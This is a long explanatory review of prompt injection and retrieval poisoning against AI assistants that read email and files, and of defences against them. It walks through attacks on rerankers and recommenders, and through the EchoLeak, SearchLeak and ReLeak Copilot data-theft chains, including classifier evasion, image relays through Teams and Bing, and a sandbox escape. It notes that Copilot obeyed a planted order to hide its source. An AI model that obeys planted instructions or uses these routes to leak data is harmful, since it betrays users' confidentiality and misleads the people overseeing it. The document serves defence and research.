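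Zou and colleagues considered three kinds of attacker: someone who edits Wikipedia, someone who publishes a website, and an insider who adds files to a company's store. Email adds a fourth, because anyone with Dana's address can put text in her mailbox. Zou and colleagues found that rewording the questions and filtering by perplexity were both insufficient defences. An instruction detector would do no better against an email that only gives the wrong rent, since a wrong rent looks the same as a right one unless something else in the mailbox contradicts it.

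### Orders addressed to the reranker

A reranker is meant to correct the retriever's mistakes, but one built on a language model can also follow instructions in the text it is ranking. *The Ranking Blind Spot* (2025) described two such attacks. In the first, a passage contains an instruction to choose that passage. In the second, the passage contains a new definition of relevance, written so that the passage meets it.

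Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, reproduced these results and tested more models. They had each model rank a few passages, then planted the instruction in one it had not ranked first. When GPT-4.1-mini compared two passages or picked the best of four, it switched to the passage with the instruction more than 96% of the time. Llama-3.3-70B did so more than 99% of the time. Larger models were generally more vulnerable, probably because they follow instructions better, although the smallest Qwen3 model was an exception.

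The researchers then measured how much the attack damaged a full list of search results. A keyword search supplied 100 candidates and a language model reordered them. The researchers scored the reordered list with nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most relevant items are near the top of the first ten. The last column below gives the lowest score from the four versions of the attack they tried.

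| Reranking model | Score without attack | Score under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL (3B) | 0.695 | 0.691 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.673 | 0.283 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.720 | 0.090 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.716 | 0.160 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.729 | 0.074 |

Keyword search alone scored 0.506, so under attack four of these five rerankers ranked results worse than keyword search did without them. However, this test planted an instruction in every irrelevant candidate, which nobody could do to Dana's mailbox. A single hostile email would do less harm to the list as a whole, but it could still reach the top. The success rates for individual choices are a better guide to that risk.

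The two Flan-T5 models were the exception. About 3% of the attacks succeeded against them when they compared passages or picked the best of four. Flan-T5 is an encoder-decoder model, in which one part of the network reads the whole input and another writes the output, while the other models in the table use a single network that processes text from left to right. The researchers suggest that reading in both directions reduces the weight of an instruction at the end of the text, but they did not test that explanation. The Flan-T5 models also failed to produce a usable answer when asked to sort a whole list, so they would not suit every system.

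Attacks tended to work better on short documents, where the injected instruction makes up a larger share of the text. Many emails are short, so a mailbox could be more exposed than a store of long reports.

### Getting a product recommended

Sellers may adapt their text to influence what an assistant recommends, a practice called generative engine optimisation. It ranges from writing clearer product descriptions to planting instructions. Earlier studies reported success rates of up to about 80% for the strongest attacks, but those studies placed the altered description directly in the model's context instead of relying on the system to retrieve it.

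*Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, tested seven published attacks on a complete system. A retriever returned ten products from Amazon's product search data, a reranker kept five, and a model recommended three. In the tests below, the attacker altered the description of the product that the reranker had originally ranked last of the ten. The figures are percentages, averaged over two retrievers.

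| Attack | Retriever returned the product | Recommended if retrieval is assumed | Recommended in the full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order to the model | 59 | 44 | 15 |
| Persuasive text refined by a language model (three methods) | 88–95 | 50–57 | 40–54 |
| Token strings optimised against the model (three methods) | 71–77 | 1–2 | 1–2 |

The fixed command lost most of its effect because it diluted the product description, making it less relevant to the search. Persuasive text kept the description relevant, so it usually survived retrieval. One of the three methods did slightly better in the full system than when retrieval was assumed. The studies that skipped retrieval therefore overstated the threat from crude commands but were roughly right about well-written text.

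The reranker often helped the attacker. When the altered products were assumed to have been retrieved, adding a reranker raised attack success by an average of 16.5 percentage points, because it moved those products up the list. Passing on only the reranker's top five products instead of all ten reduced that increase by 4.6 points.

Ready-made detectors missed the attacks that mattered most. Prompt Guard 2 detected the fixed order with an F1 score of 95.6%, but its F1 was at most 0.5% on the three kinds of persuasive text. After further training on attacks for 104 searches, its average F1 across all seven attacks rose to 96.9%. When only about one product in ten carried an attack, F1 fell to 81.2%, and about 29% of the products it flagged were harmless.

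Yin and colleagues conclude that these attacks are easy to detect. This holds for the seven methods they trained their detector on, but they did not test it on a new method or against an attacker who adapted to it. They also used one fairly small model, Qwen3-8B, for both reranking and answering. A real shop could also use sales and customer ratings, which are harder to fake than a description.

### Controlling what enters the store and how much it counts

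The most direct defence is to limit who can add to the store. Mu and colleagues list access control and filtering before retrieval among the protections. These work well for a store of company policies, where a few named people can approve each document, but less well for an inbox, because Dana needs mail from people she has never met.

Her company could still keep outside mail in a separate index and search it only when a question calls for it. It could also limit outside senders to, say, two of the five places. That would stop an attacker from filling the context with several emails but would sometimes exclude a genuine message, since the landlord's agent is an outsider too. A limit for each sender would exclude fewer genuine messages, but an attacker can get round it with several addresses.

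Weighting by source is more flexible. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) gives each retrieved document a trust score with three parts, each between 0 and 1:

$$\text{trust}=0.45\,s+0.35\,c+0.20\,r$$

Here $s$ is the standing of the source, $c$ is how well the document agrees with the others, and $r$ is its relevance to the question. Relevance has the smallest weight because attackers try to maximise it. The system drops documents that score below 0.35.

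Suppose a stranger's email matches Dana's question perfectly but agrees with nothing else in the results. An unknown source has $s=0.5$, so the email scores $0.225+0+0.20=0.425$ and stays. A trusted source has $s=1$, which alone contributes 0.45, so everything from it stays. This keeps genuine documents, but also anything an attacker sends from a colleague's hijacked account.

In the experiments, the planted documents came from sources already tagged as poisoned, with $s=0.1$. At that value, the stranger's email would score 0.245 and the system would drop it. But a company cannot tag an attacker's address before it knows about the attack. If it gave every unknown sender 0.1, it would also drop a new supplier's first email unless that email agreed with the other results.

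*Utility Under Attack* (2026), which tests weighting by source in an assistant's stored memory, points out the same weakness in its main experiment. Only the planted entries were labelled "untrusted", so the label identified them perfectly. To correct for this, the study also used collections with mixed sources. In Dana's mailbox, most mail from unknown senders is harmless, so giving their mail a low weight would protect her from some attacks but also hide useful messages.

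### Filtering what the retriever returns

Anomaly filters look for items whose perplexity or vector position differs from the rest. They take little compute, but an attacker can make a planted text resemble ordinary ones. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) found that lightweight filters alone were not enough against its attack, which keeps the planted text fluent. Combining defences at the retrieval and answering stages gave the strongest protection. *GuardRAG* (2026) looks for suspicious structure across the retrieved items as a group, because several planted texts that support one false answer may each look normal alone.

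Another option is a reranker that treats passages only as data, such as a cross-encoder, which reads a question and a passage together and outputs only a relevance score. This gives it much less opportunity to follow instructions in the passage, but it can still give a higher score to a passage that merely seems relevant. The Flan-T5 results show that rerankers can differ greatly in resistance, but they are not direct evidence for cross-encoders because Flan-T5 is trained to follow instructions.

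Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *MINE*, published a filter that keeps relevant sentences instead of searching for attacks. It cuts the retrieved text into short spans, turns each into a vector, and looks for a group of spans that is close to the question and whose members are close to each other. Let $u$ be the cosine similarity between the question and the centre of the group, and let $V$ be the average squared distance of the spans from that centre. The filter tries to maximise

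$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-u^2)-0.4\,V$$

The first part grows as the group becomes more relevant, and the second penalises a scattered group. For example, a group of sentences about the Leeds lease with $u=0.8$ and $V=0.3$ scores about 0.39. If adding an order to forward a salary file lowers $u$ to 0.7 and raises $V$ to 0.5, the score falls to about 0.14, which favours leaving the order out. Checking every possible group would take too long, so the software gives each span a weight, adjusts the weights step by step, and keeps the spans with the highest weights.

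Without the penalty for scatter, the filter simply kept the spans most similar to the question, and the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-70B was 7.6%, compared with 0.6% for the full method. When there was no attack, the filter lowered accuracy only slightly, from 92.5% to 92.2%.

The researchers compared the filter with other defences on questions about encyclopedia passages. Each cell below shows the percentage of correct answers followed by the attack success rate for Llama-3.1-70B. The long texts averaged about 4,000 words.

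| Defence | Fixed attacks, short texts | Adaptive attack, short texts | Adaptive attack, long texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4 / 70.5 | 13.7 / 90.2 | 2.9 / 98.9 |
| Repeating the question after the text | 68.2 / 29.4 | 80.0 / 16.3 | 58.5 / 39.8 |
| RAGDefender, a filter that groups similar passages | 37.4 / 52.3 | 29.1 / 40.8 | 30.3 / 56.9 |
| A trained detector that removes instructions | 69.0 / 0.0 | 6.2 / 0.0 | 23.2 / 0.0 |
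| MINE | 91.9 / 0.6 | 85.5 / 4.8 | 65.1 / 23.2 |

Across all three models and five fixed attacks, the success rate against MINE never exceeded 1.15% on short texts or 3.31% on long ones. The adaptive attacker, who knew the method and its settings and planted two passages that matched the topic of the text, succeeded against MINE almost a quarter of the time on long texts. The trained detector stopped this attack completely, but with it the model could answer few of the questions.

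Attacks on a mailbox resemble the adaptive test more than the fixed ones. An email that asks the assistant to record the rent increase as agreed is about the lease, so a relevance filter may well keep it. Phan and colleagues also distinguish planted orders, which usually change the subject, from planted false facts, which must be on the subject to work. MINE therefore offers little protection from an email that gives the wrong rent. It also assumes ordinary prose, and may handle tables, code and other structured data badly. Its tests used questions with short answers, which are easier to match to a few sentences than a request to summarise a month of correspondence.

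### Answering from each passage separately

A system can limit the influence of a false passage even when the passage looks genuine. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposed RobustRAG, in which the model answers the question from each passage separately and software then combines the answers. A hostile passage can corrupt the answer drawn from it but cannot change how the model reads the other passages.

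The simplest way to combine them is a vote. Suppose Dana asks what rent the two sides have agreed for the Leeds office, and the retriever returns five passages. Three genuine ones give £40,000, a fourth doesn't mention the rent, so it isn't counted, and a hostile one gives £52,000. The correct figure wins by three votes to one.

The vote also comes with a guarantee. Let $w$ be the number of votes for the leading answer among the genuine passages, $v$ the number for the runner-up, and $m$ the number of hostile passages. The hostile passages can add at most $m$ votes to the runner-up, so the leading answer is certain to win if

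$$w-v>m$$

In Dana's case, $w=3$, $v=0$ and $m=1$, so the condition holds. Nothing the attacker writes in the hostile email, including an instruction, can change the result. The next table compares this case with two where the method fails.

| Retrieved passages | Votes for £40,000 | Votes for £52,000 | No vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hostile, three with the answer | 3 | 1 | 1 | Correct |
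| Three hostile, two with the answer | 2 | 3 | 0 | Wrong |
| One hostile, one with the answer | 1 | 1 | 3 | Tie |

If three of the retrieved passages are hostile, the attacker has a majority and no way of counting votes can help. This could happen if someone sent Dana several emails about the rent, each matching her question well enough to push out a genuine passage. Limiting outsiders to two places would prevent this, provided the genuine passages came from inside the company and agreed with each other, because three votes against two would satisfy the condition.

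When only one genuine passage has the answer, a single hostile email is enough to produce a tie. This is often the case in mailboxes, where an agreed figure may appear in just one message. Having several copies of a message doesn't solve the problem, because a colleague who forwards a false email adds a vote for it. The assistant could at least report the tie and show Dana both figures with their senders, which is more useful than a confident answer based on one of them.

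Most answers are sentences rather than options on a list, and two correct answers may use different words. Xiang and colleagues therefore developed two other ways of combining answers. One collects the keywords from each separate answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and has the model write a final answer from the frequent ones without seeing the passages again. The other builds the answer token by token, adding up the probabilities the model gives each possible next token when it reads the passages separately, so no passage can add more than 1 to a token's total.

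RobustRAG was tested with ten passages, one of them hostile, on small models that are now old. Without a defence, planted instructions and false facts succeeded up to 100% of the time. RobustRAG cut the success rate to 15% or less in every case. When there was no attack, its keyword method on Mistral-7B answered 71% of short-answer questions about recent news correctly, compared with 69% for an ordinary system.

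The researchers also calculated certified accuracy, the share of questions the model was guaranteed to answer correctly whatever a hostile passage said. On the same news questions, the model answered 71% correctly, but certified accuracy was 38%. With multiple-choice answers, where a plain vote works, certified accuracy was 71%. It fell as the number of hostile passages grew, and reached zero when five of the ten passages were hostile.

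These guarantees are unusual in this field because they hold against attackers who know the defence, but they cover only questions for which enough genuine passages contain the answer. The method took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as an ordinary system. Some versions also gave fewer correct answers when there was no attack, by up to seven percentage points on short questions. Giving the model three passages at a time removed that loss but weakened the guarantee, because there were fewer separate answers to count.

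Xiang and colleagues did not extend the method to questions that require facts from several passages. Dana's original question, about where things stand on the lease, is one of these. One email may contain the landlord's offer, another her company's reply, and a third the deadline. No single passage holds the whole answer, so there is little to vote on. The researchers suggest breaking these questions into simpler ones and answering each separately, which would work only if enough genuine passages supported each part.

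Giving every passage one vote also ignores useful information about its source. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) keeps a guarantee that holds with high probability but gives more influence to passages with a higher search rank or a more reliable source. Xiang and colleagues had left out rank because an attacker can manipulate it, so a verified source is a safer basis for the weights.

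## Text that makes the assistant reach for data beyond the request

Voting and limits on outside mail help keep Dana's answer about the rent accurate, but they do not protect the rest of her files. Her assistant can open anything she can, so a stranger's email could get it to open a salary file or a board paper that has nothing to do with the lease.

Ravia (2025) found this problem in Microsoft 365 Copilot and named it "LLM scope violation" in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. Ravia compares the model to a Unix program that runs with its owner's rights, whoever starts it. Another program with fewer rights can use it to open a protected file, which is the confused deputy problem that David C described.

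Ravia wanted a separate name because a narrow category can lead to a specific defence. The warning sign here was an email from outside the organisation that referred to information beyond the email itself. A check for this would not depend on suspicious wording, but it would also flag an outsider's ordinary request for an internal file, unless the check also took into account whether Dana had asked the assistant to act on the request.

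### Why checking Dana's permissions is not enough

A common safeguard is permission-filtered retrieval, in which the search returns only items that the user may open. Let $M$ be the set of items that match a search and $P$ the set that Dana has permission to open. The assistant can then retrieve only items in both sets:

$$M\cap P$$

Suppose the company stores two million items and Dana may open 60,000 of them. The filter keeps the other 1,940,000 away from her assistant, and so from anyone who manages to steer it, but all 60,000 remain exposed. If a planted email leads the assistant to search for salaries, $M$ changes. The salary file then passes the filter because Dana, who manages a team, may read it, and the formula does not include the stranger's rights.

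Copilot works within the user's permissions. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes how an attacker who controls Copilot effectively inherits the victim's access without logging in. This permission filter also depends on permissions being set correctly. If someone has mistakenly shared a salary file with the whole company, every employee's assistant can retrieve it.

Narrowing access to each request adds another set, $T$, containing the items that the request calls for:

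$$M\cap P\cap T$$

For the question about the lease, $T$ might be the Leeds office folder and Dana's correspondence with the landlord's agent, which would reduce the number of items at risk from 60,000 to perhaps 200. A planted email could still lead the assistant to search for salaries, but the search would return nothing.

This works only if the software fixes $T$ from Dana's request before the model reads any retrieved text. If the model can widen $T$ after reading a stranger's email, the stranger can influence the limit. The restriction also means that if Dana goes on to ask how the rent compares with the Manchester office's, either she or a rule must give the assistant access to another folder.

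Narrow access still leaves the 200 items exposed. They may include a note of the highest rent the company would pay, which the other side in the negotiation would want. Private data can also enter the context without a search, so the limit has to cover that data too. Ravia lists the chat history and details preloaded into the conversation among the things an attacker could have taken from Copilot.

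### Microsoft 365 Copilot, from EchoLeak to ReLeak

Copilot answers employees' questions using their mail, files and Teams chats. Three disclosures since June 2025 show how its protections against theft of that data failed.

Willison's blog post *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, which shares Ravia's title, describes a "lethal trifecta" behind such thefts. A system becomes dangerous when it combines access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. An assistant that reads a mailbox has the first two by design, so the obvious place to stop a theft is where data leaves the system.

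The scores in the table use CVSS, a standard scale from 0 to 10 that combines how easy a flaw is to exploit with how much harm it can do. They come from INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) and Antipov's *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (2026), a Russian news report. Antipov could not confirm public scores for two of the ReLeak flaws.

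| Disclosure | CVE number | How the attack began | How data got out | Score | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, June 2025 | CVE-2025-32711 | An unopened email | An image request relayed by Teams | 9.3 | May 2025 |
| SearchLeak, June 2026 | CVE-2026-42824 | A clicked link | An image request relayed by Bing | 6.5 | By 4 June 2026 |
| ReLeak, December 2026: images | CVE-2026-124115 | An unopened email | An image request relayed by Bing | Unconfirmed | 15 November 2026 |
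| ReLeak: generated files | CVE-2026-124132 | An unopened email | A link in a file that Microsoft's servers processed | Unconfirmed | 11 November 2026 |
| ReLeak: code | CVE-2026-78501 | An unopened email | Code that Copilot ran | 8.6 | 17 September 2026 |

SearchLeak scored lower partly because it needed a click. Without that requirement, and with everything else the same, the CVSS formula would have given it 7.5 instead of 6.5. Microsoft labelled the flaw "critical", although 6.5 counts as medium on the CVSS scale, so a company that sorts flaws by score alone would have ranked it too low.

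#### EchoLeak

Ravia's team at the security company Aim Security reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. The attack began with an email that the victim did not have to open. The researchers wrote the email to be relevant to many common workplace questions, and it stayed in the mailbox until Copilot retrieved it while answering one.

Microsoft had a classifier to keep injected instructions away from the model. The email got past it because its requests seemed meant for the human recipient and it never mentioned AI. Ravia considers such an email inherently difficult, though not impossible, to detect, and the later results from the LLMail-Inject contest fit that view.

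Copilot also removed external links from its answers. A web address can contain data, and whoever runs the server at that address receives the data when someone opens the link. The filter recognised the usual way of writing a link but missed some less common ones. An attacker using such a link would still have needed the user to click it. But the same gap let images through, and a browser loads images automatically, so the attacker did not need a click.

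The next obstacle was a content security policy, a list of the addresses from which a web page may load material. The attacker's server was not on the list, so the browser would not load an image from it. But the list included a Microsoft Teams service that fetched content from other addresses on request. The browser sent the request to Teams, which passed it and the data in it to the attacker.

Copilot normally names the sources it has used, which might have alerted the user. But the attacker's email included an instruction not to mention it, and Copilot complied. This safeguard failed because the same model that read the attacker's text also selected which sources to name. Ordinary software could instead list every item it placed in the context, so a stranger's email would appear regardless of its contents.

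Microsoft made its first repairs in April 2025 and completed the fix in May, according to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public information. Microsoft made the changes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Public disclosure followed on 11 June.

Ravia calls EchoLeak the first zero-click flaw in a major AI application that caused concrete damage to security. Willison describes it as an extended version of data thefts already seen in a dozen products. Both descriptions are reasonable, because hiding data in a link was a familiar method, but the attack was new in that the victim did not have to do anything unusual.

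#### SearchLeak

SearchLeak used a link, whereas the other attacks here relied on a retrieved email. Researchers at Varonis, another security company, found that a link to Copilot's enterprise search could contain a search query, and that Copilot treated the query as instructions. If an employee clicked an attacker's link, Copilot followed the attacker's instructions to search the employee's mail and files. The exposed data included security codes, meeting notes and private company files.

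The link led to a genuine Microsoft site. According to ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026), phishing and web address filters may have difficulty detecting such a link. Blocking all outside mail from Copilot's search would not have stopped this attack, because the instruction came from the link.

Once Copilot had found the data, two more safeguards failed. Microsoft's software turned any HTML in Copilot's answer into harmless plain text, but only after Copilot had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it requested the attacker's image before the cleaning began. The content security policy allowed the request because it went to Bing, whose image search fetched the image from the attacker's server.

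Varonis points out that flaws like the last two have been familiar for years. The attack needed every step in the chain, and the AI component made the older flaws useful to an attacker. Microsoft stated in its record of 4 June 2026 that it had fully mitigated the vulnerability and that nobody had exploited it.

The list of permitted addresses that Ravia published in 2025 already included Bing. It had about 30 entries, some covering whole families of sites. The fix for EchoLeak evidently did not stop every listed service from relaying requests.

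#### ReLeak

The team behind EchoLeak became Cato AI Labs after Cato Networks acquired Aim Security in September 2025. On 3 December 2026, the team disclosed three more attacks, which *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) describes as zero-click chains for taking data out of Copilot. Each began with an email that Copilot retrieved during an ordinary request. Microsoft's injection protections blocked none of them, according to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026).

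Like SearchLeak, the image attack used Bing as a relay, but it required no click. Cato reported its findings between 29 July and 20 August, weeks after Microsoft had recorded SearchLeak as fixed, so a similar route through Bing had stayed open.

Another attack used Copilot's ability to create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. Copilot saved a document containing a link with confidential data in its address, and Microsoft's servers sent the data out when they processed the file in the background. In Cato's tests, this happened one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the document. Restrictions on the user's browser could not have prevented it, because the request came from Microsoft's servers.

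The remaining attack used Copilot's tool for running Python code. The code runs in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from everything else. Microsoft promises in its documentation that no network traffic enters or leaves the sandbox, but the researchers broke the isolation and sent data directly to an outside server. In August, Rubrik Zero Labs had also reported an escape from Copilot's sandbox that started from a single Word document (Knight, 2026, *AI sandbox escape uncovered in Microsoft Copilot flaw*).

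In 2025, Copilot could not send email by itself, so the EchoLeak researchers had to get data out through its displayed answers. By 2026 it could also create files and run code, and each ability gave the Cato team another way to extract data. The team complains that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato has a commercial interest in saying so because it sells AI security products, but the return of the Bing relay within months of an earlier fix supports the claim.

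Cato's researchers also used AI agents to write test cases, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt. This reduces the human effort needed to find gaps between safeguards. Microsoft can use the same method, but it has to close every gap because an attacker needs only one complete route.

Microsoft took between 28 and 50 days to fix the code flaw and between 87 and 109 days to fix the image flaw, depending on when in Cato's reporting period it learned of each. Customers could not install these fixes themselves. A company that relies on a hosted assistant should therefore know in advance how to cut off the assistant's access to outside mail or sensitive files while a flaw remains unfixed.

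### How strong the evidence of harm is

There is no known case of criminals using any of these flaws. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Microsoft had found no evidence of attacks using EchoLeak. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, also listed no exploitation in its assessment, which appears in the vulnerability record reproduced by GCVE (2025). CISA judged that attackers could automate the attack and that its technical impact would be total. For ReLeak, AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) gives the same range of fix dates as Antipov and Faisal, and also reports that Cato knew of no real attacks.

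Most of this reassurance comes from Microsoft and the companies that found the flaws. Microsoft can monitor its own servers better than anyone else can, but EchoLeak looked like an ordinary broken image to the victim, so customers would have had little reason to report it. The absence of known victims is good evidence against a large campaign, but weaker evidence against a few careful attacks.

Ravia and Varonis showed that each route worked, but neither gives a success rate, so their results cannot be compared with the percentages from AgentDojo or the email contest. A company deciding whether to connect an assistant to its mail can learn more from the number of separate safeguards that failed in one product than from any of the severity scores.

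### When the borrowed power is an action

An assistant that controls other software lets an attacker borrow more than reading rights. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, studied this in Google's Gemini assistants. They use the word "promptware" for prompts that attackers design to harm an application or its users. Their attacks arrived through ordinary emails, calendar invitations and shared documents. They demonstrated 14 scenarios in five threat classes:

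| Threat class | What the planted text affects |
|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | The current conversation |
| Permanent memory poisoning | Information the assistant stores and uses in later conversations |
| Tool misuse | The tools the assistant is already using, such as a calendar |
| Automatic agent invocation | Another part of the assistant, such as the one that controls devices in the home |
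| Automatic app invocation | Other applications on the user's phone |

The consequences included stolen data, spam, video streaming without the user's approval, and control of home devices. The last two are the clearest scope violations, because answering a question about the day's appointments does not require control of the camera or the heating. The limit on each request should therefore cover tools as well as files.

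The researchers rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high or critical risks to users. After they reported the attacks, Google deployed dedicated mitigations, and the researchers judged that the risk could fall to between very low and medium. These ratings are structured judgements about likelihood and harm, and don't measure how often the attacks worked before or after the mitigations. The lower ratings are still a sign that a vendor can reduce this risk considerably without withdrawing the assistant.

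### Closing the ways out

In the Copilot cases, the filters on links and images failed for different reasons. EchoLeak used a format that the filter did not recognise, and SearchLeak's image loaded before the filter ran. Varonis recommends cleaning an answer as the browser displays it. That would have fixed the timing error in SearchLeak, but would not by itself have fixed EchoLeak, because the filter would still have missed the format.

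A stricter design shows the model's answer as plain text, without rendering any links or images. A link written in an unusual way then produces only odd characters on the screen. Dana would lose charts and clickable references, which is inconvenient when an answer is based on several documents. The developer can safely restore most of the references by having ordinary software build the links from its own record of the retrieved items. The model could choose which document to cite but could not write the address.

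Restricting outbound addresses made these attacks harder even though it didn't stop them. In EchoLeak and SearchLeak, the browser blocked direct requests to the attacker's server, so the researchers had to find a permitted service that would relay the request. Ravia's team first found a relay in SharePoint that required the victim to accept an invitation, and needed further work to find one that did not. That effort might discourage an ordinary criminal.

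The weakness was in Microsoft's list of permitted addresses. Microsoft trusted its own domains, but a trusted service that fetches any address it receives gives access to the whole internet. Varonis advises companies to check their own lists for such services. A company that builds its own assistant can do this, but a Copilot customer depends on Microsoft to do it.

Reddy and Gujral recommend blocking every address by default and permitting only those the assistant needs, with no entries that cover whole families of sites. Where images are necessary, they suggest a proxy that fetches an image only if its address has a valid, unexpired signature. Only the developer's software could produce that signature, so the proxy would reject any new address an attacker created to carry stolen data. These restrictions require extra maintenance, and some legitimate images and integrations will stop working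 until someone approves them.

A content security policy applies only to the browser, so ReLeak's generated files and code did not have to get past one. A company therefore needs equivalent limits on every server that opens the assistant's files or runs its code. It should also test those limits instead of relying on the documentation, since the promised isolation of Copilot's sandbox failed in practice. These limits may stop background features such as link previews from working, and will prevent code that needs a live data source from running.

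Even with these routes closed, the assistant can still go beyond its task. It may read the salary file and put a figure from it in Dana's answer. She could then forward the answer to the landlord's agent without noticing the figure. Limits on outbound traffic therefore work best alongside limits on what enters the context.

### Keeping outside mail away from private files

Excluding external emails from retrieval stops an attack earlier, before the model reads the attacker's message. Reddy and Gujral argue that EchoLeak would fail by design if Copilot never used emails from unknown external senders to answer questions about internal projects. They propose that the assistant use internal sources by default, include external ones only when the user explicitly asks, and avoid combining the two in one answer.

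It is unclear whether Copilot's customers could have done this in time. Ravia wrote that, to the team's knowledge, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack, but Aim Security's Q&A page, *EchoLeak*, says organisations can configure Copilot to ignore external emails. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft's patches introduced such options. If the setting arrived with the fix, that would explain why the two accounts differ. Nobody has published a test of the setting against these attacks.

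The rule would make the assistant much less useful to Dana, because an answer from internal files alone might omit the landlord's latest offer. If she explicitly included outside mail but the assistant could not combine it with internal documents, she would get separate summaries of the agent's emails and the draft lease, and would have to compare them herself. The rule suits someone who mainly asks about company policies much better than someone who deals with suppliers all day.

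The internal-only default also lets in outside text that a colleague has forwarded or saved to a shared folder. Reddy and Gujral are inconsistent about how well it works. Their table of defences lists it as failing to stop zero-click theft, but in the text they expect it to stop EchoLeak. It would have stopped EchoLeak as it happened, because the model would not have received the email. The table's rating is reasonable for text that reaches the store by an internal route. They ran no experiments, so the table records what they expect each defence to do.

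Companies can instead keep the most sensitive files away from the assistant. Aim Security mentions data loss prevention tags, which are labels software uses to restrict how a document is handled. If the salary file has such a label and Copilot enforces it, a planted email cannot extract the file through Copilot. Dana would also have to open the file herself whenever she had her own question about salaries. That seems acceptable for a few highly sensitive folders, but a company that labelled most of its documents would have little use for the assistant.

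A less restrictive option is to ask Dana before the assistant gains new access. Reddy and Gujral suggest requiring consent before the assistant contacts an external address, which might have given a victim of EchoLeak a chance to intervene. But EchoLeak relayed the data elsewhere through a Microsoft Teams address, so a message asking whether Copilot may contact that address would have looked normal.

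A question about the data would be easier for Dana to judge. If she has asked about a lease and the assistant asks to open a salary file, the mismatch is obvious. This check is weaker if the assistant asks for the Leeds office budget, which she might reasonably think it needs. The assistant must also ask rarely, or Dana will probably start approving requests without reading them.

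## Designs that limit what a misled assistant can do

Any of the defences described so far can fail, so a designer can assume that hostile text will sometimes mislead the model and work out which harms the rest of the system can still prevent. If ordinary software controls which files the assistant opens and where it sends data, a misled model may give a user a wrong answer but cannot send the user's salary file to a stranger.

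### Two quick checks on a design

The simpler check is to look for the "lethal trifecta", which the software developer Simon Willison applied to EchoLeak: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. Dana's assistant has all three. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Willison argues for removing one completely, because even if a detector catches 95% of attacks, an attacker can keep trying until one gets through.

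Willison's collection *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* covers Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that OpenAI released widely in June 2026. It tries to keep a misled assistant from sending data out by limiting outbound network requests, which also reduces what ChatGPT can do. OpenAI warns that an injection can still make an answer less accurate.

Such limits can have gaps, as Copilot's did. Anthropic had restricted the web addresses that Claude could open, to stop attackers from getting it to build one containing private data. But Claude could also follow links on pages it had already opened. In July 2026, Willison described how Ayush Paul had used this gap to extract a user's name, home city and employer without Claude writing any address itself. Anthropic has since closed the gap.

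The trifecta covers only theft. An attacker who gets the assistant to delete Dana's mail or accept a contract does not need to receive any data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) therefore broadens the last condition to include any change the assistant can make. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrusted text, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should have a person or another reliable check supervising it. Dana's employer would have these options:

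| Property to restrict | What the assistant could still do | What Dana would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted text | Read and answer mail from trusted senders | Help with mail from new contacts |
| Private data | Read strangers' mail and act on it, without her mailbox or files | Almost everything she uses it for |
| Unsupervised action | Read everything, but write only to trusted recipients or after approval | Some speed |

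Willison welcomed the rule in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) but soon pointed out a flaw. The rule treats an assistant that reads untrusted text and can change things as safe if it has no access to private data. Such an assistant can still do harm, for example by filling a shared calendar with false bookings. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not prevent false statements in an answer, or help when a user confirms a warning without reading it.

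### Six ways to separate reading from acting

These checks identify a dangerous combination of properties, but Dana needs an assistant with all three. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences.

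| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives the results | Nothing through the results, which the model cannot use either |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any results | Change the content of a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model processes each item and returns a restricted result, such as yes or no | Get its own item classified wrongly |
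| Dual LLM | One model plans without reading untrusted text, and another reads that text without any tools | Corrupt the values that the reading model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a complete program before any untrusted text arrives | Change the content that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | Software removes text from the context once later steps no longer need it | Influence the steps that take place before its removal |

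An action selector suits a customer service menu but could not summarise Dana's mail. For an email and calendar assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend fixed plans, the dual LLM and generated code. In one example, a user asks the assistant to send the day's schedule to a manager. A fixed plan already names the manager, so a hostile calendar entry cannot add a recipient, but it can change the content of the message.

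The patterns work by limiting what an assistant can do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable safety guarantees while it depends on current kinds of language model, so they ask which narrower agents would still be useful.

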